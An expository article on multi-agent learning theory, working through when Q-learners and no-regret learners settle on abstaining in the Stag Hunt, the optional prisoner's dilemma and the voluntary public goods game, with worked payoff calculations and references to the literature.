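# Whether learning agents in repeated games converge on not playing

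## What counts as not playing, and how learning agents are modelled

Some repeated games let a player stay out by sitting out a round, dropping a partner, or doing nothing while others act. A learning agent is a program that adjusts its choices according to the rewards they bring, and researchers in several fields have asked when such agents settle on staying out. An agent may stop playing because it has learned that the game is not worth playing, or it may stop before it has learned whether it is, and the two cases look alike from the outside.

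The popular image of a machine that learns not to play comes from the film *WarGames* (1983). A military computer with control over American missiles runs a simulated nuclear war and then tries to launch real weapons. Two of the characters make it play tic-tac-toe against itself, and every game ends in a draw. It then runs through its nuclear scenarios, finds no winner in any of them, and announces that "the only winning move is not to play." The film is fiction and provides no evidence about real learning systems, but people still refer to it. Crick (2026) returns to it in *Which games not to play* to think about AI, automation and the limits of delegation. Researchers have since put language models into simulated nuclear crises, though the theory starts from much smaller games.

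### Four ways of not playing

An agent abstains when it sits out one round and takes a fixed payoff that does not depend on what the others do. Someone who skips this week's card night to work a paid shift has abstained, and can come back next week. The research literature often uses other terms for this choice. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), for example, write about "loners" and voluntary participation in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*.

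Leaving means ending a partnership. A tennis player who replaces her doubles partner has left in this sense, but she plays as much tennis as before.

For a learning agent, quitting for good is very different from abstaining, because an agent that abstains can try the game again later and correct a mistake, while one that quits gets no more experience to learn from. A shopkeeper who closes the shop and sells the lease, for example, has quit.

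Finally, an agent can stay in the game and do nothing, while its payoff still depends on what the others do. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) uses a test problem in which agents on a grid collect items. Each agent has six actions: four moves, "collect", and doing nothing. In the version with a common reward, an idle agent gains a point whenever another agent collects an item. Doing nothing can also help the team. In one two-agent version, the best joint plan has one agent walk to an item that needs two collectors and wait there for the other.

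The film's "not playing" is of this last kind. A country that holds its fire can still be attacked, so its payoff is not fixed. The film's line therefore describes a different choice from the one in results on abstaining.

### Best replies and the outside payoff

Formally, a game consists of players, the actions available to each, and the reward each receives for every combination of actions. Albrecht and colleagues discuss the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can hunt a hare alone. In their version, a player who hunts a hare receives 3 or 2, depending on what the other hunter does. Replacing those two rewards with a single fixed one turns hare hunting into abstaining. The fixed reward is called the outside payoff, L, and here L = 3. The first number in each cell is the reward for the player who chooses the row.

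| | Other hunts | Other abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Abstain** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

A best reply is the choice that gives an agent the highest payoff, given what the others do. In this game, each player's best reply is to do the same as the other, since hunting yields 4 instead of 3 if the other hunts, and abstaining yields 3 instead of 0 if the other abstains. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best reply to the rest. This game has three. In one both players hunt, in another both abstain, and in the third each hunts with probability 3/4. So abstaining can be an equilibrium even though both players would do better if they both hunted.

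If the other player hunts with probability p, hunting has an expected payoff of 4p, so it beats abstaining when p is above L/4. This threshold is 3/4 for the table's L = 3 and 1/4 for L = 1. Whatever the other player does, the best reply is to abstain if L is above 4 and to hunt if L is below 0.

In a repeated game, the players face the same payoff table each round, so their choices can depend on what happened before. A hunter might join the hunt only if the other hunter joined last time. Albrecht and colleagues note that players who know which round is the last may behave differently near the end. Modellers can avoid this by letting the game continue after each round with a fixed probability γ. With γ = 0.9, the game lasts ten rounds on average.

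### How Q-learning works

A reinforcement learning agent starts without knowing the payoff table. It tries an action, receives a reward, and adjusts its policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In Q-learning, the agent does this using a table whose entries, Q(s, a), estimate the long-run reward from taking action a in state s. The modeller chooses what counts as a state. In *Emergence of Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated Games with Reinforcement Learning*, Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2023) define it as both players' last moves. With two actions per player, there are four states and the table has eight entries.

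After every round the agent changes one entry, the one for the action it has just taken:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\right]$$

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state that follows, and the max term is the highest entry for that new state. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old estimate is replaced by new experience. Ding and colleagues treat it as a measure of memory, since an agent with a high α forgets faster. The discount factor γ sets how much weight future rewards get. It is the same γ as the probability that the game continues, because a reward that may never arrive is worth proportionally less.

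Take the hunting game with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. Hunting together forever is then worth 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40, and abstaining forever is worth 30. Say both players hunted last round and the agent's entry for hunting again stands at 36. It hunts, but the partner stays at home. The reward is 0, and suppose that the best entry in the new state is 30. The entry becomes

0.9 × 36 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 30) = 32.4 + 2.7 = 35.1.

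If the partner had turned up, the sum would have been 0.9 × 36 + 0.1 × (4 + 0.9 × 36) = 36.04. A failed hunt lowers the estimate by 0.9 and a successful one raises it by 0.04, so the agent needs about twenty successful hunts to make up for one failure. This imbalance arises because the estimate is already close to its maximum of 40, so it doesn't hold in general.

The two parameters can determine the outcome of a game. Ding and colleagues had two Q-learners play the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can cooperate (bear a cost that benefits the other) or defect (take the benefit without bearing the cost). When both had strong memory and gave the future a lot of weight, they came to act much like "win-stay, lose-shift", which repeats a move that went well and switches after one that went badly, and cooperation stayed high. With weaker memory and less weight on the future, both ended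 up defecting. Zheng and colleagues, in their account of the same work, describe another range of parameter values in which short-sighted players who learn from history keep up some cooperation.

In much of the older work on cooperation, agents instead copy more successful neighbours, which requires them to see what those neighbours earn. Experiments cited by Zheng and colleagues give some support for this as a model of people, with imitation accounting for roughly 62% of strategic choices. In other models, agents compute a best reply to what their opponents have done so far. This requires them to know the payoffs, while a Q-learner needs only its own rewards.

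### Exploration

An agent that always picked its highest entry could get stuck. Once abstaining has the higher estimate, the agent abstains, receives its payoff of 3 and updates only the entry for abstaining. The entry for hunting stays where it was after the last failed hunt, even if the partner has since become reliable. A standard Q-learner can't correct it while abstaining because it doesn't observe the foregone payoff, which is what it would have received by hunting.

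The usual remedy is to make the agent explore by trying actions that do not currently look best. In the simplest scheme, the agent picks an action at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest entry. Zheng and colleagues use ε = 0.01 in the prisoner's dilemma results they plot. With two actions, half of the random draws land on the preferred action, so the agent tries the other one about once in 200 rounds. Albrecht and colleagues start their grid agents at ε = 1, where every action is random, and lower it to 0.05 over the first 80,000 steps.

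Under softmax choice, the agent picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/T), where Q is the action's estimated value and T is a "temperature". If one of two actions has an estimate 1 higher than the other, the agent picks it 73% of the time at T = 1, about 52% at T = 10, and over 99.99% at T = 0.1. The agent therefore often tries actions that look slightly worse but rarely tries ones that look terrible, whereas the random scheme tries both equally often.

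Under either rule, an agent that never stops exploring will still play occasionally. Saying that it has settled on abstaining means that it abstains when it is not exploring.

### Why several learners are harder than one

For a lone learner in an unchanging environment, the average reward of an action in a given state stays the same, so more trials give a better estimate of it. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) gives the usual criterion for the agent's learning rate. Over time, the rates must sum to infinity, so that the agent can overcome a bad start, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that the estimates can settle. A rate of 1/t in round t meets both conditions, but a constant rate of 0.1 fails the second.

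When both agents learn, each keeps changing its behaviour in response to the other. In the hunting game, a single hunt yields 4p on average, where p is the probability that the partner hunts. If both begin at random, with p = 1/2, hunting yields 2 on average and abstaining yields 3, so both hunt less, p falls, and hunting becomes even less rewarding. With an outside payoff of 1 instead of 3, the same start tends to lead to joint hunting. Albrecht and colleagues describe this feedback loop for the Stag Hunt, where it can lead independent Q-learners, agents that each run their own copy of the algorithm and ignore the others, to the equilibrium with the lower payoff for both. Each agent may still have an accurate estimate of what hunting yields against a partner who has learned not to hunt.

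In other games, the agents may never settle on a strategy. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the example of rock-paper-scissors, where one agent favours paper, the other learns to play scissors, the first adapts to that, and so on.

For these reasons, the conditions on the learning rate are usually not enough to guarantee convergence once several agents learn together. Albrecht and colleagues report that the known guarantees cover only restricted kinds of game and mostly only particular algorithms. They summarise a 2010 analysis by Wunder, Littman and Babes of an idealised form of independent Q-learning, with infinitely small steps, in two-player, two-action games. The learners always reach a Nash equilibrium in some classes of game and never do in one class, while in others the outcome depends on further conditions. The prisoner's dilemma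 is one of the conditional cases, and its learners can behave chaotically while getting a higher average reward than they would at the equilibrium. The hunting game is also conditional under the same classification, because it has two equilibria without randomness, one of which is better for both players.

Independent learners sometimes do better in practice than theory suggests. In the two-agent grid task, they found the best joint plan sooner than a central learner that chose for both agents, because each had 6 actions to try in each state, while the central learner had 36.

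### What it means for behaviour to converge

Albrecht and colleagues normally reserve the word "convergence" for cases where the policies themselves approach a solution of the game, such as a Nash equilibrium, as experience grows without limit. Two hunters who come to abstain in every round have converged in this sense.

In some games, only the players' average behaviour settles. In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails; one wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal odds. *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) treats the game as the standard example of cycling under the replicator dynamic, a rule by which an action becomes more frequent when it earns more than the average. Play keeps circling, while its average over time approaches the equilibrium. *On the Impossibility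 of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with No Regret Learning* (2020) makes the same distinction for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If learners do as well in the long run as the best single action in hindsight, their average play reaches equilibrium, but their round-to-round behaviour need not settle.

Behaviour can also cycle without its average settling. Lloyd Shapley found the classic case in 1964, in a game that resembles rock-paper-scissors, with three actions per player. Each learner chose a best reply to the record of the other's past play. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, describe how play in this game spirals away from the only equilibrium into a cycle of six steps. They point out that a stable cycle of four steps does average out to an equilibrium, and cite a proof that longer stable cycles do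 not in two-player games whose equilibrium mixes all the actions.

Adding randomness through softmax choice over accumulated payoffs does not remove stable cycles. Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that a cycle is stable under best-reply learning exactly when it is stable under the replicator dynamic, which amounts to this kind of softmax choice. The speed of learning may matter more. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) attributes the failure to settle to players adapting too quickly to each other's moves. Cycling is not always bad for the players, since in a three-player relative of Shapley's game, payoffs along the cycle can be much higher than at the equilibrium.

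Suppose a researcher finds agents abstaining half of the time. The agents may choose at random each round, or they may alternate between long spells of hunting and long spells at home. Or half of the runs may have ended with everyone hunting and the other half with everyone abstaining, in which case every run settled and the 50% is only an average across runs. Separating these cases requires round-by-round records of individual runs. A levelled-off reward curve is not enough because, as Albrecht and colleagues warn, rewards can stop changing while the policies meet none of the definitions of convergence.

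## The optional prisoner's dilemma: what equilibrium theory predicts

In the optional prisoner's dilemma, abstaining protects a player against a dishonest partner, whereas in the hunting game it protected against an absent one, since a player who turned up alone got nothing. Two stamp collectors who arrange a swap by post face this game. Each can send the stamp (cooperate), send an empty envelope (defect), or call off the swap (abstain). If either calls it off, both receive the outside payoff L, which is 2 here.

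| | Cooperate | Defect | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 2, 2 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| **Abstain** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

The payoffs follow the ranking that *The Impact of Irrational Behaviours in the Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) describes as common in the literature. Defecting on a cooperator gives the highest payoff, followed by mutual cooperation, abstaining, mutual defection and cooperating with a defector.

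### Equilibria of a single round

Call the players Anna and Ben, and suppose that Ben cooperates with probability c, defects with probability d and otherwise abstains. Anna's expected payoffs are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{cooperate:}\quad & 3c + 2(1-c-d)\\
\text{defect:}\quad & 5c + d + 2(1-c-d)\\
\text{abstain:}\quad & 2
\end{aligned}$$

Defecting earns Anna 2c + d more than cooperating, which is positive whenever Ben might play. So if both of them play with some probability, neither cooperates in equilibrium. But with c = 0, defecting earns Anna 2 − d, less than the 2 she gets by abstaining. She should then abstain with certainty, which contradicts the assumption that she sometimes plays. So in every Nash equilibrium, at least one player abstains with certainty and both receive 2.

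There are many such equilibria. Suppose Anna abstains. Ben gets 2 whatever he does, so any choice is a best reply. Abstaining is a best reply for Anna only if defecting would not give her more, which means 5c + d + 2(1 − c − d) ≤ 2, or d ≥ 3c. Ben must therefore be at least three times as likely to defect as to cooperate. For example, he could always abstain, always defect, or cooperate a quarter of the time and defect the rest.

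Nothing in the payoffs keeps Ben within that limit. While Anna abstains, his choice affects neither her payoff nor his own, so he has no reason to prefer defecting to cooperating. If he drifts to even odds, defecting would pay Anna 3, and she has a reason to come back as a defector. Once she is back, Ben does badly by cooperating and turns to defecting or abstaining, after which Anna does better by abstaining again. (In populations of agents that copy one another, the three strategies can replace each other in an endless cycle, as Szabó and Hauert describe in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games with optional participation*.)

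Suppose turning up carries a small charge, such as postage, so that a player who turns up gets 1.9 instead of 2 when her partner abstains. The best reply to an abstaining partner is then to abstain as well, and by the argument above, mutual abstention is the only equilibrium.

### Changing the outside payoff

If L is below 1, say 0.5, defecting has a higher expected payoff than abstaining whenever the partner might play. The game then has two equilibria: both players defect, or both abstain. Mutual abstention is an equilibrium only because neither player can start a game alone.

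For L between 1 and 5, at least one player abstains in every equilibrium of the single-round game, by the same argument as for L = 2. Abstaining is a best reply when the partner's ratio of defecting to cooperating is at least (5 − L)/(L − 1), which falls as L rises. At L = 4, abstaining is a best reply even to a partner who cooperates three times as often as they defect. When L is 5 or more, it is a best reply to any strategy.

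So the single-round prediction does not change when L passes 3. However, mutual cooperation would give both players more than abstaining if L is below 3, and less if L is above 3.

### Repeating the game

The folk theorem describes which average payoffs a repeated game can have in equilibrium when the players care enough about the future. A pair of payoffs is possible if some pattern of play would produce it and it gives each player more than the other could hold them down to. Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2024), in *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion*, give a version for players who remember only a limited number of past rounds, in which equilibrium payoffs come as close as desired to the target pair.

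Without the option to abstain, Ben can hold Anna to an average of 1 by always defecting. With it, she can guarantee herself 2 by abstaining in every round. The option adds no new average payoffs, since players could already average 2 each by alternating between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, but it raises the minimum each player will accept. Suppose Ben always cooperates while Anna defects in every other round, which gives her 4 on average and him 1.5. The folk theorem allows this in the ordinary game, because 1.5 is more than 1, but not in the optional game, where Ben can get 2 by abstaining. On a graph of the payoff pairs the theorem allows, raising the minimum from 1 to 2 removes three quarters of the area.

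The option also makes cooperation harder to enforce. Suppose Anna and Ben cooperate until one of them defects and then punish forever. Under permanent cooperation, Anna averages 3 per round. In the ordinary game, a defection brings her 5 once and 1 in every later round. With discount factor γ, she has no reason to defect if

$$3 \ge 5(1-\gamma) + 1\cdot\gamma, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \gamma \ge \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

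This strategy is known as grim trigger, and *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2021) gives the same threshold in general form, as the gain from one defection (5 − 3) divided by the gap between temptation and punishment (5 − 1). In the optional game, Ben can't credibly threaten to hold Anna at 1, because she would abstain and get 2. The worst permanent punishment is therefore worth 2 per round, and the condition becomes

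$$3 \ge 5(1-\gamma) + 2\gamma, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \gamma \ge \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

If γ is the chance that the game continues, the game must last three rounds on average instead of two. No other punishment lowers this threshold, because Anna can always abstain.

The same calculation gives 2/(5 − L) for every outside payoff L below 3. When L is below 1, the option to abstain makes cooperation easier to enforce, because permanent abstention is a credible punishment that pays less than mutual defection. When L is above 3, players cannot sustain cooperation however patient they are. Each player can guarantee L by abstaining, while two players who both play earn at most 6 between them in a round, which is less than 2L. Every equilibrium of the repeated game therefore pays both players exactly L.

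| L | Equilibria of a single round | Least ratio of defecting to cooperating for which abstaining is a best reply | Discount factor needed for lasting cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Both defect, or both abstain | None: defecting is better | 4/9 |
| 2 | At least one abstains | 3 | 2/3 |
| 2.5 | At least one abstains | 5/3 | 4/5 |
| 4 | At least one abstains | 1/3 | None is enough |

Permanent abstention remains an equilibrium of the repeated game at L = 2, however patient the players are, because neither gains by playing while the other abstains. With γ = 0.9, Anna and Ben also have equilibria in which they cooperate forever, or cooperate on weekdays and abstain at weekends. Equilibrium theory alone does not determine which of these outcomes they reach, so we need to examine whether learning leads them to one.

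### What no-regret learners do on average

A learner's regret after T rounds is the difference between what the best single action would have earned over those rounds and what the learner did earn:

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[\,u(a, b_t) - u(a_t, b_t)\,\right]$$

Here a_t is the learner's action in round t, b_t is the other player's, and u is the learner's payoff. A no-regret learner is one whose regret per round shrinks to zero, or falls below it, as T grows. Boone and Mertikopoulos (2023), in *The equivalence of dynamic and strategic stability under regularized learning in games*, recall the well-known result that if all players are no-regret learners, the long-run frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria.

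A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over pairs of actions. If a referee drew a pair from it each round and told each player which action to take, neither player would do better on average by ignoring the referee and always taking one fixed action. In the optional prisoner's dilemma, for example, the referee could tell Anna and Ben both to cooperate in 1/5 of rounds on average, tell Anna to abstain and Ben to defect in 2/5, and reverse those roles in 2/5. Each player then averages 2.2. Anna would gain nothing by ignoring the referee, because she would average 2.2 by always defecting, 2 by always abstaining and 1.4 by always cooperating.

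The players in this example cooperate with each other in a fifth of all rounds, which never happens in a Nash equilibrium of the single-round game. The no-regret result therefore does not imply that learners end up abstaining. It does imply that a no-regret learner averages at least 2 per round in the long run, because "always abstain" is one of the fixed actions in the comparison.

Long-run averages can conceal poor choices. Boone and Mertikopoulos adapt an example from Viossat and Zapechelnyuk in which each player has four actions, two of them bad. Each bad action pays 1/3 less than one of the good ones, whatever the other player does. If the players switch together between the two bad actions, each earns 2/3 per round, while the best fixed action would have earned only 1/2. Their regret is therefore negative, even though they play only bad actions.

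### Which equilibria attract learners

Stronger results exist for a family of no-regret methods called "follow the regularized leader". The learner keeps a running total of what each action has earned or would have earned, and favours the actions with high totals. A penalty term keeps it from shifting all its probability to the leading action at once. The best-known method in this family is softmax choice over accumulated payoffs.

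Whether these methods settle at an equilibrium depends on whether it is strict, meaning that each player's choice is their only best reply. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020), in *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria*, proved that an equilibrium that is not strict cannot be both stable and attracting, so learners who start nearby cannot be relied on to stay near it and approach it. Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos (2021), in *Survival of the strictest*, showed that strict equilibria attract nearby play with high probability, and that both results hold even if learners see only the payoffs of the actions they take.

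The two games discussed so far differ in this respect. In the hunting game with L = 3, mutual abstention is strict, since a hunter who turns up alone gets 0 instead of 3. Learners who start close enough to it will settle there. In the optional prisoner's dilemma with L = 2, no equilibrium of the single round is strict, because one player always abstains and the other's three choices are then equally good. With L = 0.5, mutual defection is strict and attracts learners. Raising L from 0.5 to 2 therefore removes that bad attractor but does not make mutual abstention an attractor, though adding the postage charge of 0.1 would make it one.

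Learners might still settle within some group of actions without settling on a single equilibrium. Boone and Mertikopoulos show that a group of actions for each player is stable and attracting exactly when every switch to an action outside it makes the switching player worse off. In the optional game, only the full set of actions meets this condition, so the theorem doesn't narrow down what the learners will do. Either player does better by abstaining than by staying in mutual defection, so a group that contains mutual defection must also contain abstaining. When Anna abstains, Ben loses nothing by switching to any other action, so the group must include all of his actions and, by the same reasoning, all of hers.

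Noise narrows the candidates somewhat. Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos (2025), in *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games*, added continual random shocks to the payoffs learners observe. They proved that, in any game, every player comes arbitrarily close to using a single action within a finite time, though the player may later move away from it. If play converges, it converges to an equilibrium in which no player randomises. In the optional game, this leaves mutual abstention and the two equilibria in which one player abstains while the other is set to defect. It excludes the equilibrium in which Ben cooperates a quarter of the time. None of the remaining three is strict, so the paper's results do not show that any of them is stable and attracting.

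Work on populations gives a similar result. *The Impact of Irrational Behaviours in the Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* applies the replicator dynamic to a version of the game where the payoffs also depend on a changing environment. In this version, the state in which everyone abstains is only marginally stable, so a standard test does not show whether small disturbances grow or die out.

### Q-learners in the repeated game

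The results so far concern learners who repeat the single round without making their choice depend on past moves. Q-learners with a memory can learn strategies for the repeated game, such as grim trigger. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that strictness helps keep these learners at an equilibrium too. Here, an equilibrium is strict if any departure, after any history, leaves the player who departs strictly worse off. If the agents' Q-tables start close enough to that equilibrium's values, and the learning rates are small and shrink over time, then with high probability the agents' preferred actions never change.

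Permanent abstention does not meet this condition. If Ben always abstains, Anna can defect in one round, get 2, and go back to abstaining without losing anything. Cooperation backed by a threat of permanent abstention also fails this condition, because neither player loses by departing from the punishment once it has begun.

A temporary punishment can do better. Suppose Anna and Ben cooperate after a round of mutual cooperation or two consecutive rounds of mutual defection, and otherwise defect. With γ = 0.9, permanent cooperation is worth 30. A player who defects gets 5 and then faces two rounds of mutual defection before cooperation resumes. From the start of those two rounds, play is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 30 = 26.2, so defecting yields 5 + 0.9 × 26.2 = 28.6, less than 30. During the punishment, a player could abstain to get 2 instead of 1, but this would restart the two rounds and yield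 2 + 0.9 × 26.2 = 25.6, less than 26.2. Every deviation lowers the player's payoff, so this equilibrium is strict. The equilibrium holds for any γ above about 0.71, slightly more than the 2/3 needed with permanent punishment.

The theorem therefore covers some forms of lasting cooperation in the optional game but not lasting abstention. Its support for cooperation is limited, because the guarantee applies only to Q-tables that already start near the right values. For agents who remember two rounds, each table has 243 entries, one for each combination of 81 possible histories and three actions. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues leave open how large the neighbourhood around each equilibrium is, and hence how often learners would end up in it from an arbitrary start.

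*Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026) calculates bounds on these neighbourhoods for the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Its agents hold their strategies fixed for a long batch of rounds, learn the best reply and then revise. They remember only whether both players cooperated in the last round, so each has four strategies. Always defecting is an equilibrium, and so is a forgiving form of grim trigger (cooperate only if both just cooperated) when γ is high enough. For the payoffs used here, the paper's formula gives a threshold of about 0.56 when agents explore 10% of the time, compared with 1/2 without exploration.

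If agents switch straight to the new best reply, a random start leads to grim trigger in a quarter of cases and to permanent defection in the rest. If they move their estimates only part of the way, grim trigger's share can be as low as 1/16 and is never more than 3/4. The share varies because, when one agent plays grim trigger and the other always defects, each one's best reply is to adopt the other's strategy, so whichever changes first determines where both end up. When updates are gradual, an agent with more to gain from changing tends to switch sooner. Martucci and colleagues conclude that slower updating can favour cooperation or defection, depending on the payoffs. In their simulations, with 2,000 runs per setting, cooperation became more common as agents valued the future more and explored less.

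Q-learners do not always stay at a strict equilibrium either. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) shows how they can leave permanent defection. The agents first learn to cooperate after mutual defection while still defecting after mutual cooperation. They then either return to permanent defection or learn to keep cooperating, which gives the win-stay, lose-shift pattern that Ding and colleagues also observed. This is consistent with the result of Askenazi-Golan and colleagues, which assumes that learning starts close to the equilibrium's values and that learning rates are small. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022), the simulated Q-learners had no memory of past moves, so neither could retaliate. Yet for a wide range of payoffs, they alternated irregularly between periods of cooperation and defection instead of settling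 on mutual defection.

Exploration can also destroy an equilibrium or create one. Under the strategies above, agents ordinarily make the moves they intend, but a Q-learner also makes random moves that affect its partner. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) therefore treats each learner, at any moment, as facing a fixed environment made up of the game and the opponent's current strategy, including its random moves.

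The same reasoning applies to a single round of the optional game in which Ben abstains, except that with probability ε he picks one of the three actions at random. He then cooperates and defects equally often, whereas he would have to defect three times as often as he cooperates to keep Anna out. Her expected payoff from defecting is 2 + 2ε/3, slightly more than the 2 she gets by abstaining. If she does defect, Ben's best reply is still to abstain, provided ε is at most 3/5. When ε is below 3/5, "one abstains, the other defects" is a strict equilibrium among agents that explore this way, while mutual abstention is not an equilibrium. With ε = 0.01, Anna's advantage is only 0.007 per round, which random variation in a learner's estimates could easily hide. An observer would see almost no games take place whether both agents were set to abstain or one was set to defect.

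Exploration is especially damaging when punishment is permanent. *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* pairs a Q-learner with a fixed partner that plays grim trigger, defecting forever after the learner's first defection. The learner also learned grim trigger, but several of its value estimates remained wrong because, after defecting once, it could no longer observe the payoff from continued cooperation.

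### Promises made before the game

If repetition doesn't determine the outcome, players might try to influence it by making a promise beforehand. Song and Han (2025), in *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied this in a one-round game. Each player first decides whether to accept a joint commitment. If both accept, the commitment forms and each pays a cost, but neither has to honour it. Whether or not it forms, each player then cooperates, defects or abstains. The payoffs are 2 for defecting on a cooperator, 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating with a defector, and the outside payoff ranges from 0 to 1. A strategy specifies whether to accept and which move to make if the commitment forms and if it doesn't, so there are 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 strategies.

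In this model, agents in a population of 100 occasionally copy one another's strategies instead of learning from their own rewards. They are slightly more likely to copy higher earners. An agent copies another that earns 1 more with a probability of about 52%, compared with 50% for one that earns the same. New strategies appear so rarely that each has usually taken over or died out before the next arrives. Song and Han calculated the share of time the population spends with each strategy.

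The option to abstain made agents slightly more willing to accept the commitment than in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, unless the outside payoff was very high, but it did not make them keep the commitment. Cooperation fell almost to zero as soon as the commitment cost anything, and abstaining became more common as the outside payoff rose. According to equilibrium theory, this is because both players have already paid for the commitment when they choose their actions, so it does not change how cooperating, defecting and abstaining compare.

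Song and Han then added an institution that rewards agents for keeping the commitment. Under a strict rule, only those who cooperate receive the reward, while a flexible rule also includes those who abstain. With an outside payoff of 0.1, a strict reward above roughly 0.75 moved the population from mostly defecting to mostly cooperating. That threshold is lower than 1, the level above which cooperating would be better than defecting whatever the partner did. Agents who accepted the commitment and then defected became rare, replaced by agents who cooperated only when a commitment had formed.

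The flexible rule also promoted cooperation at moderate rewards, but it let agents accept the commitment, abstain and still collect the reward. Cooperators and abstainers receive the same amount, so the reward gives neither an advantage over the other. As the outside payoff rose, these abstainers spread and displaced conditional cooperators, which did not happen under the strict rule.

More cooperation did not always mean higher total payoffs. Song and Han excluded the rewards from welfare because the institution loses as much from them as the players gain. When the reward was 0.5 or less, the flexible rule produced higher welfare over a wide range of outside payoffs, because it let players take a good alternative when they had one. A higher commitment cost shifted the advantage back to the strict rule. Under both rules, a high enough cost left the population with a net loss even when most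 members cooperated.

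## The voluntary public goods game: one game, three kinds of learner

When one of two players abstains, neither can play. In a larger group, the others can still play, but whether a player benefits from cooperating can depend on how many take part.

Suppose five neighbours can farm a shared vegetable plot for a season. Each neighbour who joins either brings seed worth 1 (contributes) or comes empty-handed (free-rides). These are the group versions of cooperating and defecting. The harvest is worth r times the seed, and everyone who joined gets an equal share of it. A neighbour who abstains works in her own garden and earns the outside payoff, σ. If n_C neighbours contribute and n_D free-ride, each earns

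$$\begin{aligned}
\text{contribute:}\quad & \frac{r\,n_C}{n_C+n_D} - 1\\
\text{free-ride:}\quad & \frac{r\,n_C}{n_C+n_D}\\
\text{abstain:}\quad & \sigma
\end{aligned}$$

This is the voluntary public goods game. Theorists usually assume that σ lies between 0 and r − 1, so that abstaining is better than joining a group of free-riders but worse than joining a group where everyone contributes. They also assume that r is smaller than N, the number of people invited. With N = 5, r = 3 and σ = 1, one neighbour's payoffs are as follows.

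| What the other four do | Contribute | Free-ride | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All contribute | 2 | 2.4 | 1 |
| All free-ride | −0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| One contributes, three abstain | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |

Free-riding is the best choice when most others contribute, abstaining when most free-ride, and contributing when most abstain. So when one choice becomes common, another becomes more attractive.

The return to contributing depends on group size. A contributor gets back r/S of her own seed, where S is the number of people who joined. In a group of five that is 0.6, so she loses 0.4 by contributing, but in a pair it is 1.5, so she gains 0.5. Contributing therefore beats free-riding whenever fewer than r people take part, which EvoLudo's *Volunteering in Public Goods games* describes as relaxing the social dilemma.

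Yet a free-rider always earns exactly 1 more than a contributor in the same group, because both get the same share and only the contributor paid for seed. Contributors can still earn more on average, because their own seed always adds to what their group shares. Suppose participants meet in random pairs and half of them contribute. A contributor earns 2 with another contributor and 0.5 with a free-rider, an average of 1.25. A free-rider earns 1.5 with a contributor and 0 with another free-rider, an average of 0.75.

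The table leaves out the case where all four of the others abstain. In some models the game then does not take place, and the lone participant receives σ. In others the formulas still apply, so she farms the plot alone and earns r − 1, which is 2 here. Universal abstention is therefore an equilibrium under the first rule, because nobody gains by joining alone, but not under the second if σ is below r − 1, because anybody would gain by joining.

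### Populations that copy success

*Oscillations in Optional Public Good Games* (Hauert, De Monte and colleagues, 2001) and its journal version, *Replicator dynamics for optional public good games* (2002), analyse the game in a large population whose members copy one another. Each member sticks to one of the three choices, and random groups of N are invited to play. From time to time, a member compares her payoff with that of another member chosen at random. If the other member earns more, she switches to that member's choice with a probability proportional to the difference.

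Let x_i be the share of the population that makes choice i, and P_i the average payoff from it. The share then changes at the rate

$$\dot{x}_i = \sum_j x_i x_j (P_i - P_j) = x_i\,(P_i - \bar{P}),$$

where P̄ is the average payoff in the whole population. The product x_i x_j reflects how often members with choices i and j meet, and the payoff difference determines which way they switch. This is the replicator dynamic. If 30% of members contribute and earn 1.5 while the population average is 1.2, the contributors' share grows at a rate of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 per unit of time. A choice that nobody makes can't return, because there is nobody to copy.

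In this model a lone participant receives σ. If a share z of the population abstains, free-riders earn more than contributors by

$$P_D - P_C = 1 + (r-1)z^{N-1} - \frac{r}{N}\cdot\frac{1-z^N}{1-z}.$$

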